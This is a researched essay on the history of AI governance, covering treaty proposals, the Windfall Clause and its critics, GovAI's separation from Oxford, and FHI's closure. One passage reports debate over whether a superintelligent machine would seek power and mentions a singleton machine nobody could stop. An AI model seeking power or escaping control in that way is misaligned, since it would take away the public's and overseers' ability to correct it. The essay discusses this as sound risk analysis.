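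Better algorithms can produce more capable systems with the same number of calculations, so a fixed limit on calculations would gradually permit more dangerous systems. The draft therefore also bans some research, which is harder to police than a data center. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes some ways to police such research, such as securing the algorithms and data that companies already have, and preventing the spread of AI systems that could do the banned research themselves.

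The treaty would stabilize the world without giving anyone the right to build superintelligence. It would avoid one of the difficulties of 1946 because no single agency would have to run an all-important project. But the United States would still have to give up its lead, inspections could still leak secrets, and two governments would have to suppress AI projects in countries that refused to join. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their plan does not exist and that the plan creates some risk of authoritarianism, though they think the present course creates more. They also estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

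In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a 2025 working paper, Bostrom himself proposes a model much less like a world authority, in which one or more companies develop general AI and people and governments around the world buy their shares. Governments would set safety rules, and international agreements could add to them. He calls the model very imperfect, but argues that it is more practical and inclusive than a national project like the Manhattan Project or an international laboratory like CERN, especially if little time is left.

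In the terms of the 2013 race model, shared ownership reduces enmity, because a team that owns part of the winner loses less by coming second. If shared ownership cut enmity from 1 to 0.5, a team with a lead of 0.2 could raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. But shares distribute money more easily than control. A small foreign shareholder can't stop the company's home government from taking it over, and someone too poor to invest gets neither income nor a vote.

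### Governments in late 2026

The official initiatives of late 2026 are far more modest than any of these plans. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

Britain wants an international agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was presenting the country as an honest broker. He gave details on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would have four guardrails:

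- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement on AI regulation before it introduces a domestic AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home.

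The compact most resembles the weakest of Dafoe's four models, an agency that sets standards. The announcement mentions no penalties, no limits on training and no body with power over a government. But Burnham's reason for acting is close to the one behind the draft treaty. He warns that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Bush and Conant also began with shared information and inspections in 1944. Washington was proposing a world monopoly less than two years later, but only after atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

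Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Burnham says that elected governments must shape the future of AI, a principle that China's leaders are unlikely to accept. A text that both countries can accept will probably demand little of either, consistent with the trade-off between breadth and depth that Cihon and colleagues describe.

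## The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), published by GovAI, proposes that AI firms sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. The firms would sign it long before anyone expected to pay. One company could adopt the proposal by itself, without the agreement between governments that plans for international control of AI all require.

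The desiderata paper had said that everyone exposed to the risks of superintelligence should share the gains, but not who should pay, how much or when. The clause specifies all three, at least roughly. *Windfall Clause*, an entry on the EA Forum, credits Bostrom with the original idea. Two of the report's six authors, Dafoe and Flynn, had written the desiderata paper with him. OpenAI was among the funders, and the lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, gave an OpenAI email address.

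O'Keefe and colleagues consider such profits unlikely but possible. Besides shifting income from wages to capital, AI may favour a few very large firms, because copying a system costs little and what it learns from one task may help with others.

### What a firm would owe

*The Windfall Clause* defines a windfall as a yearly pre-tax profit that exceeds a substantial share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. It uses 1% as a rough threshold. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of gross world product, and the report found no company that had ever reached 1%. It measures profits against the world economy because a sum that looks like a windfall today might be ordinary in a much richer world.

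Their illustrative schedule works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band of profit. The table applies it to one firm at two profit levels in 2060, including the authors' own example of $5 trillion. They expect gross world product to be $268 trillion that year, in 2010 dollars.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Rate on that band | Owed on $1.34 trillion | Owed on $5 trillion |
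|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $10.72 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $0 | $464 billion |
| Over 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$10.72 billion (0.8% of profits)** | **$488.12 billion (9.8% of profits)** |

The firm owes about 45 times as much at the higher level, though its profits are less than four times as large. It still keeps most of every extra dollar until its profits reach a tenth of world output, and half after that, so it never gains by earning less. The 1% band is mainly meant to get firms and charities used to the payments while little is at stake. A firm that has already paid would also find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

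Dividing $488 billion among the 7.6 billion people in the desiderata paper's calculation would give each person about $64 a year, compared with the paper's hypothetical income of $40,000. The money could pay for a lot of health care in poor countries, but it could not support people who had lost their jobs to AI.

### Whether directors may sign

Company directors have a duty to act in the company's interests, which could be read as forbidding them from giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Its courts usually defer to directors' business judgement and allow charitable gifts of a reasonable size. They use the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable.

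A payment under the clause could exceed that limit, but *The Windfall Clause* argues that a court should consider what the promise was worth when the directors made it. The paper compares the promise with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. The options eventually brought him over $5.3 billion before tax, which would have been absurd pay in 2005, but nobody knew then that they would be worth so much.

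To estimate the cost of signing in 2019, the authors assume a 1% chance that a firm will owe $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Taking off 10% for each year of delay reduces the value of those payments to $64.9 billion, and the 1% chance reduces it to $649 million. The largest corporate donor of 2015, Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million in that year alone. (The more usual method of discounting, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives a cost of about $1.08 billion.)

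This argument weakens as success gets closer. For a firm with a 10% chance of reaching the same profits in ten years, the paper's method gives a cost of about $170 billion, which directors would struggle to defend as a reasonable gift. The paper therefore says "the clock is ticking". It also looks briefly at China, where company law requires firms to "bear social responsibilities", but stresses that none of its authors is an expert on Chinese law.

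### Whether a court would enforce the promise

Courts don't normally enforce a promise to make a gift, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the body receiving the money, which they call the distributor, should promise something in return, such as publicising the firm's generosity. Even without such a promise, American courts tend to enforce pledges to charity, especially when someone has already acted on them.

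A shareholder might still sue to stop the payments. In Delaware the time limit for such a claim is normally three years from when the firm signs, so a shareholder who waited for the windfall would probably be too late. *The Windfall Clause* also predicts that a court would protect the distributor, as an innocent party with a contractual right to the money.

English law may be less helpful. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student considers a firm that breaks the contract early by selling its unfinished AI to a buyer who acts in good faith. A judge might regard the lost windfall as "remote speculation" and award very little. In that case, the low odds of a windfall, which make the clause easy for directors to sign, would also limit what the firm has to pay for breaking it.

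Even after a windfall, a firm could save money by breaking the contract. If it owed $488 billion and had a 70% chance of losing in court, refusing to pay would cost it about $342 billion on average, plus legal fees. The student suggests having experts value the loss, or promising a special class of shares instead of cash, because English courts are more willing to order a firm to hand over something unique. The student doesn't consider any of these remedies foolproof.

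### Why a firm might sign

A firm that signs the clause could gain goodwill immediately but would pay only much later, if ever. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor reputation. This difference could matter to AI companies competing for scarce researchers.

Signing might also make governments less likely to seize the firm or tax it heavily. The most striking precedent in *The Windfall Clause* is Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits. The case shows that a firm may want to share a windfall to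 protect itself. However, Union Minière chose the amount after it had the money, and the clause is meant to prevent firms from doing that.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) found another reason by adding the clause to the 2013 race model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Pledging money to causes that the losers also value makes losing less bad for them, as shared ownership does. If the winner gives away a share *t* of the prize, the clause lowers enmity from *e* to *e*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*), where *d* measures how little the firms value the donations, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (no better than a disaster).

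When enmity is 1, the lead is 0.2 and *d* is 0.2, pledging half the prize raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.36, and pledging all of it raises it to 1. Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain from even the strongest pledge, and gain most when the race is most dangerous, because avoiding a disaster is worth more to them than the money they give up.

The schedule in the 2020 report is much weaker than that. A firm with profits of 2% of gross world product would give away about 10% of those profits, which in this example raises safety only from 0.2 to 0.22. A clause meant to make the race safer would therefore need far higher rates than one meant only to share wealth. The model also assumes that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues show that firms rarely want to leave the agreement once they learn who is ahead, but a firm that has already won has a much stronger reason to leave.

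### Evasion and the problem of a singleton

O'Keefe and colleagues respond to several ways a firm might try to avoid paying. The contract could cover subsidiaries, so that the firm would still owe the money if it moved profits between them. A firm could not lawfully pay the money to its shareholders first, because it must allow for its debts before it pays dividends. If it sold its AI, the price would count as profit. This works less well for an early sale, when the price might be too low to count as a windfall.

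In a 2020 critique, later posted online as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike doubts that any contract could be drafted well enough to stop a firm from escaping it. He imagines a firm with yearly profits of $11 trillion. It could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on escaping the contract, a million times the $10 million that writing it might have cost. Leike doubts that courts have ever handled a case in which one side spent even a thousand times as much as the other.

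Leike admits that he made the numbers up, and they are too high for the illustrative schedule. In the 2060 economy, a firm with $11 trillion in profits would owe about $1.7 trillion, or 170,000 times the cost of the contract. A reader objected that extra lawyers add little beyond some point. That may be true in court, but a firm that rich could also try to change the law. The 2020 report suggests making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor any AI that would help the firm in court.

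These safeguards depend on somebody outside the firm. The distributor must be free to sue, and some state must be strong enough to collect what a judge awards. A singleton could defeat a court order as it could any other threat to its supremacy. If a firm became a singleton, or a government became one by taking over the firm, payment would depend entirely on the singleton's goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a firm with a windfall would be among the most powerful agents in the world and might bribe or threaten officials. They treat the survival of the rule of law as a larger problem that their contract cannot solve.

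A well-meaning world government would have little use for the clause either, because it could tax the firm. The clause is useful in a multipolar world whose states can enforce a contract against the richest company in history but cannot agree on a global tax. Bostrom suggested a singleton as a remedy for extreme inequality. The clause instead relies on a promise, which is much easier to create but which other powers must enforce.

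### Investors and rivals

An investor choosing between two equally promising firms would prefer the one that hadn't promised its profits to charity. The clause could therefore help less public-spirited firms win. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying distributors in shares and giving new investors a prior claim on the profits. They concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates bad incentives.

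Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. No signatory would then be at a disadvantage, but any one firm could block the clause by refusing to sign.

### Who would control the money

The report sketches three ways to spend the money. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would have experts from different countries give grants to the most effective projects, and outside parties could sue them for misusing the funds. A Windfall Trust would hold the money for the equal benefit of everyone alive. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to use AI on goals that governments already share, such as reducing poverty and disease.

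None of these bodies is a democratic government, and many people would prefer a tax. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxes are often more legitimate, and they suggest that a well-designed global tax should replace the clause. They argue for the clause because a firm can sign it without waiting for new legislation, and because national taxes mostly benefit the country that collects them.

Another critic fears that chief executives would be the real beneficiaries. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that a promise to benefit humanity is so vague that managers could spend the money on their own political causes. Rivals with opposite politics would then have more reason to race. Bova and colleagues' model leaves out this danger because it assumes that the winner and the losers value the donations equally. The critic proposes that all firms name the same beneficiaries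 in advance. A commenter pointed out that under the 2020 report's proposal, the money already goes to outside bodies, and the critic replied that no firm seemed to have set up such a body.

Even a perfect distributor would not control the AI, since any shares it received would carry no votes. O'Keefe and colleagues say they largely avoid the question of who should control advanced AI. A clause that worked as they intended could therefore leave a firm with great power over people who received its money.

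### Commitments and proposals since 2020

No major AI company had signed a windfall clause by the start of 2025. A 2020 question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, closed with forecasters giving a 1% chance and resolved as "No" in February 2025.

OpenAI already had something similar when the report came out. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. The company gave up this structure when it reorganised in October 2025. Nolan (2025) reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, committed $25 billion to health and to helping society withstand disruption from AI. This commitment does not rise with profits, although the foundation also owns shares in the company. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI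 Company Design Matters* (2026), the foundation appoints the company's whole board.

EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* reports that all seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. These personal pledges could amount to a very large sum, but they don't commit the company or its other shareholders to anything.

Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all describe their purpose as benefiting humanity. The clause was meant to turn such statements into an enforceable debt. A company's legal form is a weaker guarantee, because the company can change it. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI was still calling itself a benefit corporation in court after giving up that status.

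In 2026 the discussion turned to public ownership. DesignRush, a trade publication, reported in July that OpenAI had proposed giving the American government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion. Other leading AI companies would contribute similar shares to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue. If the fund received 5% of a company's profits, it would collect more than the Windfall Clause would when those profits were below about 1.3% of gross world product, and less when they were above it. It would also collect money from ordinary profits, so it wouldn't depend on a windfall.

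President Trump hinted at a public "contribution" from AI firms that month but gave few details (Chow, 2026, *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*). In October, *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) included both a windfall profits tax and public ownership among the options for American federal, state and local governments. People in other countries would benefit from either only if Americans chose to share the money.

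## How the governance centre was founded and left Oxford

When GovAI published *The Windfall Clause* in 2020, it was a small research group inside FHI, which belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. GovAI left the university in 2021, while FHI remained until the university closed it in 2024.

### From a grant to a centre

FHI had money for research on AI strategy before it had a governance team. Sandberg recalls that as FHI's work on AI risk expanded, it set up the Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Safety and then a centre for research on AI strategy, which began with a 2015 grant. Elon Musk, who had publicly praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, also donated. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough (2024) calls Musk's gift the first major funding for AI safety work.

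The governance team began at Yale, where Dafoe taught. According to GovAI, Yale's Global Politics of AI Research Group began in 2016 and Oxford's Governance of AI Program in 2017, and GovAI succeeded both in 2018. Ben Garfinkel, who now runs GovAI, was a founding member of the Yale group. GovAI dates its founding to 2018 on its website, but in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) Garfinkel counts from the Yale group and calls the organisation ten years old.

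In 2018 GovAI had five full-time researchers, a network of affiliates at other universities, and two project managers, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, who together filled one and a half positions. It began calling itself a centre that year, partly to signal that it was growing. FHI had just received £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped to start. GovAI also had $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute and worked with Baobao Zhang on a separate grant of $250,000. According to the University of Oxford, Dafoe's employment there began on 4 September 2018, eight days after he issued the research agenda.

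### Why the centre left

In 2021 DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior post. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the university said that he could not hold both jobs, and GovAI could not remain an Oxford research centre unless he did, so its leaders decided to set up an independent nonprofit.

They had already been thinking about a nonprofit, which would have much lower administrative overhead and more freedom to start new activities. Most of GovAI's members also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks by then, so it had less to lose by leaving Oxford.

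A freeze on hiring and fundraising was probably another reason for leaving, though the announcement did not mention it. The Faculty of Philosophy imposed the freeze on the Future of Humanity Institute from 2020, according to the institute's closing statement. In its report on 2021, GovAI said that leaving Oxford had made it more flexible in hiring and fundraising, among other things. Dafoe's job offer explains the timing better than the freeze does.

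Sandberg describes such departures as part of FHI's method, which was to find a neglected subject, support it until a field had formed, and then let it become independent. AI governance fits this description well. But Sandberg was writing in 2024, when FHI was about to close, and the 2021 announcement describes the move more as a response to constraints than as a planned step.

GovAI left the university but stayed in Oxford, where it still shared a building with FHI after its relaunch. It named Garfinkel as acting director, with Anderljung in charge of policy and the economist Anton Korinek leading work on the economics of AI. Robert Trager and Eoghan Stafford, who co-wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed*, continued the work on races by forming a team to model strategic behaviour. The advisory board consisted of Dafoe, the FHI philosopher Toby Ord, Ajeya Cotra, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

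### The conflict-of-interest dispute

According to the 2021 announcement, Dafoe would stay on as a co-leader while working for DeepMind. A reader objected in the comments that this created a "severe conflict of interest". Google's parent company, Alphabet, owned DeepMind, and regulation of AI companies could affect Alphabet's share price. The reader asked how the conflict would influence GovAI's research on regulation, including the research it chose not to do. The reader later withdrew a claim that Alphabet had to maximise its share price, but stood by the main point.

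Anderljung replied that GovAI would continue to study regulation. He said GovAI had been cautious in most of its policy work and had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation. He expected a board on which none of industry, government or academia had a majority. Anyone with a clear conflict of interest would also withdraw from the relevant decision, for example if GovAI ever ranked AI labs by how responsible they were.

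By the time of the relaunch, Dafoe was president, and his role was to advise and collaborate on research. GovAI's later policy, *Conflict of Interest*, gives Garfinkel the final say on most decisions. Staff and affiliates must withdraw from decisions in which they have a moderate or strong conflict, and if the conflict is strong, they must not offer an opinion either. GovAI also "does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations". The reader had wanted a permanent ban, because even the hope of a company's money might influence research, and the word "currently" allows GovAI to accept such donations later.

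These rules work best for single decisions, such as whether to publish a ranking. They do less to address the worry that GovAI might avoid some subjects, because they only require people to withdraw from decisions about projects that someone has proposed. GovAI's later work is some evidence against that worry. Its researchers helped make the case for regulating the most advanced AI developers, which include DeepMind, possibly through licences. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a licensing system can protect established companies from new rivals.

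Dafoe later chaired the advisory board. He and Cotra left it in 2024, when it became a formal board of directors. Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh then joined. Ding had measured China's AI potential for GovAI in 2018, and Ó hÉigeartaigh runs an AI research programme at Cambridge.

### Funders and legal independence

GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021 from Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (through the Survival and Flourishing Fund) and an anonymous donor. When a reader asked about the anonymous donor, GovAI said the donor was a nonprofit whose money came from outside the AI industry.

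Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has supplied most of GovAI's money. GovAI refuses corporate donations but still depends on one foundation, and it has said repeatedly that it wants a wider range of donors.

GovAI took three more years to gain full legal independence. The Centre for Effective Altruism was its first fiscal sponsor, meaning that GovAI operated under the Centre's legal status as a charity. Effective Ventures later became the sponsor, and its trustees had authority over GovAI. GovAI then separated from Effective Ventures and became an American charity with a British subsidiary, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

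### Why FHI closed

Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the Faculty of Philosophy valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. FHI wanted to hire quickly, work with companies and run conferences, and its staff found the university painfully slow. They invented a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account.

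The university also had complaints about FHI. Ough reports that FHI's staff used Gmail instead of Outlook, travelled without risk assessments, and once left the faculty paying for a guest's SIM card that they had forgotten to cancel. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

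The freeze did lasting damage to FHI. The institute had to abandon an expansion of its COVID-19 forecasts, partly because the university would have struggled to accept a grant for outside software engineers. By June 2022, FHI's staff had shrunk to its 2017 size.

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish a 1996 email in which he had made a racist claim about the intelligence of black people. Bostrom published the email himself with an apology. The university suspended him and investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff.

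In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Sandberg's final report put it more strongly, describing "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy", as quoted in Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* (2024). The university said publicly only that it regularly reviews how it organises research and had decided to close FHI after such a review. According to Bostrom, it told him privately that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with the decision.

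Neither explanation is complete, because the university has not said why FHI had become too difficult to manage, and FHI's statement leaves out its own part in the quarrel. Ough points out that the Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventional centre, had survived in the same faculty, which suggests that the rules alone did not make such work impossible. A passage in the forum post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* compares FHI to a fish that grew too big for its hole and could enlarge the hole only by upsetting the neighbours.

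GovAI left Oxford early and so avoided closing as FHI did. FHI's senior staff also discussed leaving, but they valued their connection with the university and were reluctant to give it up.

### Fellowships, regulation and computing power

After independence, training newcomers became as much a part of GovAI's mission as research. Its main programme brings in people for three months to complete a supervised project and meet others in the field. The first group had four members. These figures come from the annual reports for 2024 and 2025 and from GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024):

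| Year | Full-time staff at year's end | Spending | Fellows | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 20 | $3.9 million | 24 | 670 |
| 2024 | 30 | $6.1 million | 36 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | 40 | $11.9 million | 81 | 18,000 |

(Garfinkel's introduction to the 2025 report gives 74 fellows for that year.)

By 2025 the GovAI fellowship was receiving more than 200 applications for each place. GovAI reports that about 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. In an earlier survey, the average respondent thought the fellowship had advanced their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. Those estimates are somewhat uncertain because respondents could only guess what they would have done without the fellowship.

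The research moved towards the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Several GovAI researchers helped write *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which argues that these models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, users can misuse a model after its release, and the abilities can spread. It proposes safety standards and considers licences for developers, or a supervisory authority that could enforce the standards. In 2018, Dafoe had asked for the least intrusive way to prevent a catastrophe. A national licensing authority is one possible answer, since it could stop a dangerous model without power over much else.

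GovAI's other main subject was computing power. Regulators can detect chips, count them and deny them to particular buyers, which they can't do with algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by GovAI researchers and others, sets out these advantages but warns that badly designed controls could harm privacy and centralise power. The warning about centralised power is a much milder version of Bostrom's fear of a bad singleton.

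More recently, GovAI researchers found that some AI companies' written policies allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model. Armstrong and his co-authors had to assume in 2013 that teams in a race would respond to their rivals in a similar way.

GovAI also estimates the size of particular risks. In a December 2025 report, Luca Righetti considered what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates, but all were very uncertain.

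### Former members in companies and governments

Dafoe is still at Google DeepMind, according to GovAI's *Team* page. Joslyn Barnhart, who led applied research at GovAI after the relaunch, works there too. Anne le Roux, GovAI's first head of operations as a nonprofit, left in 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president. Emma Bluemke, who had built up the fellowships, later joined Anthropic too.

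Leung worked for OpenAI before she joined Britain's AI Security Institute, and she now also advises the prime minister on AI. Lennart Heim joined GovAI as a fellow with little experience and within two years became one of the best-known researchers on computing power. He then moved to RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments. Cullen O'Keefe, lead author of *The Windfall Clause*, directs research at the Institute for Law & AI. Zhang teaches political science at Syracuse University.

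These careers extend GovAI's reach, but they also bring back the question the reader raised in 2021. GovAI takes no money from AI companies, but it advises them on their safety policies, and some of its staff and fellows later work for them. A researcher who hopes for a job at a lab may be reluctant to criticise it, and refusing company money can't prevent that. But a lab may also make better decisions if it hires people who have spent years studying its risks.

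### GovAI in 2026

GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London in April 2025 to be closer to policymakers and other organisations and to have more people to hire from. It held its first fellowship in Washington that autumn and planned a permanent office there.

In late November 2026 its team page listed 60 people, not counting affiliates and the board. Garfinkel is executive director and John Halstead is director of research. Anderljung, who had led research and policy, is now principal researcher, and Trager leads work on international governance. The board consists of Ding, McCauley, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Toner.

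GovAI describes its central focus as the threats that general-purpose AI may pose to security. In 2025 its researchers also reported that data centres cost about the same to build in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States, and that AI speeds up legal work by 34% to 140% on most of the tasks tested. GovAI still studies company incentives and international agreements, which were in the 2018 agenda, but the data-centre study is the kind of work any economic policy institute might do.

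GovAI planned new work for 2026 on how states use AI, including for military purposes, and on the effects of automating AI research. Automating AI research is directly relevant to decisive strategic advantage, because a lab whose AI speeds up its own research is the most plausible candidate to build a lead that keeps growing.

### The evidence of influence

Oxford made large claims for FHI in its 2021 submission to the national research assessment. It said that Cotton-Barratt's evidence to a House of Commons committee in March 2016 informed the committee's call for a standing commission on AI. It also linked Bostrom's evidence to a House of Lords committee in October 2017 to two recommendations. One was for more doctoral places in AI, which almost any university witness would have supported. The other, that applicants for research grants should show they had thought about misuse, was much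 closer to FHI's concerns. However, committees hear from many people, and their recommendations do not by themselves set policy.

The submission's example from industry is weaker. It credits FHI researchers "led by Miles Brundage" with contributing to an April 2020 report on how to check AI developers' claims, although its own staff list shows that Brundage had left Oxford in August 2018. It also notes that OpenAI promised to adopt several of the report's recommendations, but OpenAI had led the report and so was partly adopting its own recommendations.

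FHI's effect on philanthropy is better documented, because people involved in the funding decisions have said what influenced them. Open Philanthropy had committed about $115 million since 2015 to work on the risks of advanced AI. Its chief executive named *Superintelligence* among the reasons he came to take those risks seriously, and a programme officer confirmed by email that Bostrom's work had contributed to its decisions. Much of FHI's influence on governments may therefore have come through the organisations that this money supported, including GovAI.

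Most of the evidence for GovAI's influence since 2021 comes from GovAI itself. Witnesses cited *Frontier AI Regulation* in testimony to both houses of Congress, which shows that people involved in the debate read it. GovAI also says the American government was exploring one of its proposals, to make companies that rent out computing power check who their customers are. But the federal document it links to dates from January 2021, before GovAI published its paper on the idea, so the paper cannot have been the origin.

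Official roles are stronger evidence, because they put GovAI's staff among the people writing the rules. Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their legal obligations. Other staff were seconded to the British department responsible for AI before and after the first global AI Safety Summit in 2023, and Garfinkel helped write the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. Measuring their influence would require knowing which passages would have been different without them, and drafting committees rarely publish that.

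*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 paper by Dafoe and others, led to the creation of a $15 million foundation to fund research on building AI systems that can cooperate with people and with one another.

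## Why the questions changed: rival explanations and criticisms

In 2005 Bostrom asked whether the world might need a single supreme authority. By 2020 researchers at the same institute were asking how AI firms should share their profits and how much Americans trusted Facebook. They have written a great deal about what they expected from AI but much less about why they chose their subjects.

One explanation is that the institute's researchers came to doubt that a single project would get far ahead of all the others. Another is that Bostrom kept working on the singleton question while his colleagues turned to studying politics. Political scientists may have preferred questions they could answer with data, or the group may have feared that officials and donors would ignore talk of world control. More than one of these explanations could be true.

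### Doubts about a sudden breakthrough

Garfinkel, who now runs GovAI, examined the case for a sudden leap more closely than most of his colleagues. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel 2018), he urged effective altruists at a London conference to be more sceptical. He explained why in a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020).

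Garfinkel thought the classic accounts assumed a "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI does narrow tasks for years and changes little. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a single system about as capable as a person at almost everything, and it soon becomes far more capable. Writers had argued at length about the jump from human level to superintelligence, but he thought they mostly took the earlier jump from narrow AI to human level for granted.

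He found it at least as plausible that AI would expand smoothly, taking over more tasks each year as individual systems became more general and more independent. By the time one system could do everything a person can, many others would already have transformed the economy. Eric Drexler, a colleague at FHI, had suggested that specialised systems might instead do most of the work, as specialised workers do in a modern economy.

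Garfinkel also questioned the claim that a superintelligent machine would probably seek power because most possible goals would lead it to. He compared this to predicting that an aeroplane with ten windows will fly with at least one open because 1,023 of the 1,024 possible combinations have an open window. Engineers don't choose among those combinations at random. This matters for singleton theory because one of Bostrom's possible singletons was a machine that nobody could stop.

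In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel wrote that the smoother progress is, the harder it is to imagine one group getting far ahead. He put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at between 0.1% and 1%. The FHI philosopher Toby Ord had put it at about 10%. One reader objected that a lead of a few months might be enough even if progress was fairly smooth, and Garfinkel admitted that he didn't know how uneven progress would have to be.

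Developments since then fit his smooth picture fairly well. Several companies have built highly capable models, and by March 2026 the best Chinese one was only slightly behind the best American one in users' ratings. Drexler's suggestion fits them less well, because the leading systems have become more general. The old scenario remains possible, since a lab that automates its own research could still pull far ahead of its rivals.

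It is less clear that such doubts changed what people studied. Garfinkel was confident that average views had shifted in the three years before 2020, that fewer people expected sudden progress and that concerns about AI had become more varied. But one participant in the discussion recalled that the main positions were already visible in 2016, that few individuals changed their minds, and that the average moved because younger people with other views joined. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that his own experience was closer to Garfinkel's.

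The dates also count against this explanation. Dafoe had drafted his agenda by July 2017, before Garfinkel's talk, and he still took the possibility of sudden progress seriously after it. In his 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, he suggested that many of the abilities AI lacked might depend on one missing ingredient, such as a good model of the world. A machine with such a model could read a physics textbook and combine what it learned with everything else it knew, so it might gain several abilities at once.

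### Three ways of looking at AI

Dafoe described his position more fully in a 2020 essay, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*. He wrote that many people came to the field from a "superintelligence perspective", which focuses on one machine, or a few, far more capable than any human. He also presented two other perspectives. In the first, there is an ecology of many AI systems, some of them more like services or companies than like agents. In the second, AI is a general purpose technology, like electricity, and can change wages, surveillance and military power without becoming superintelligent.

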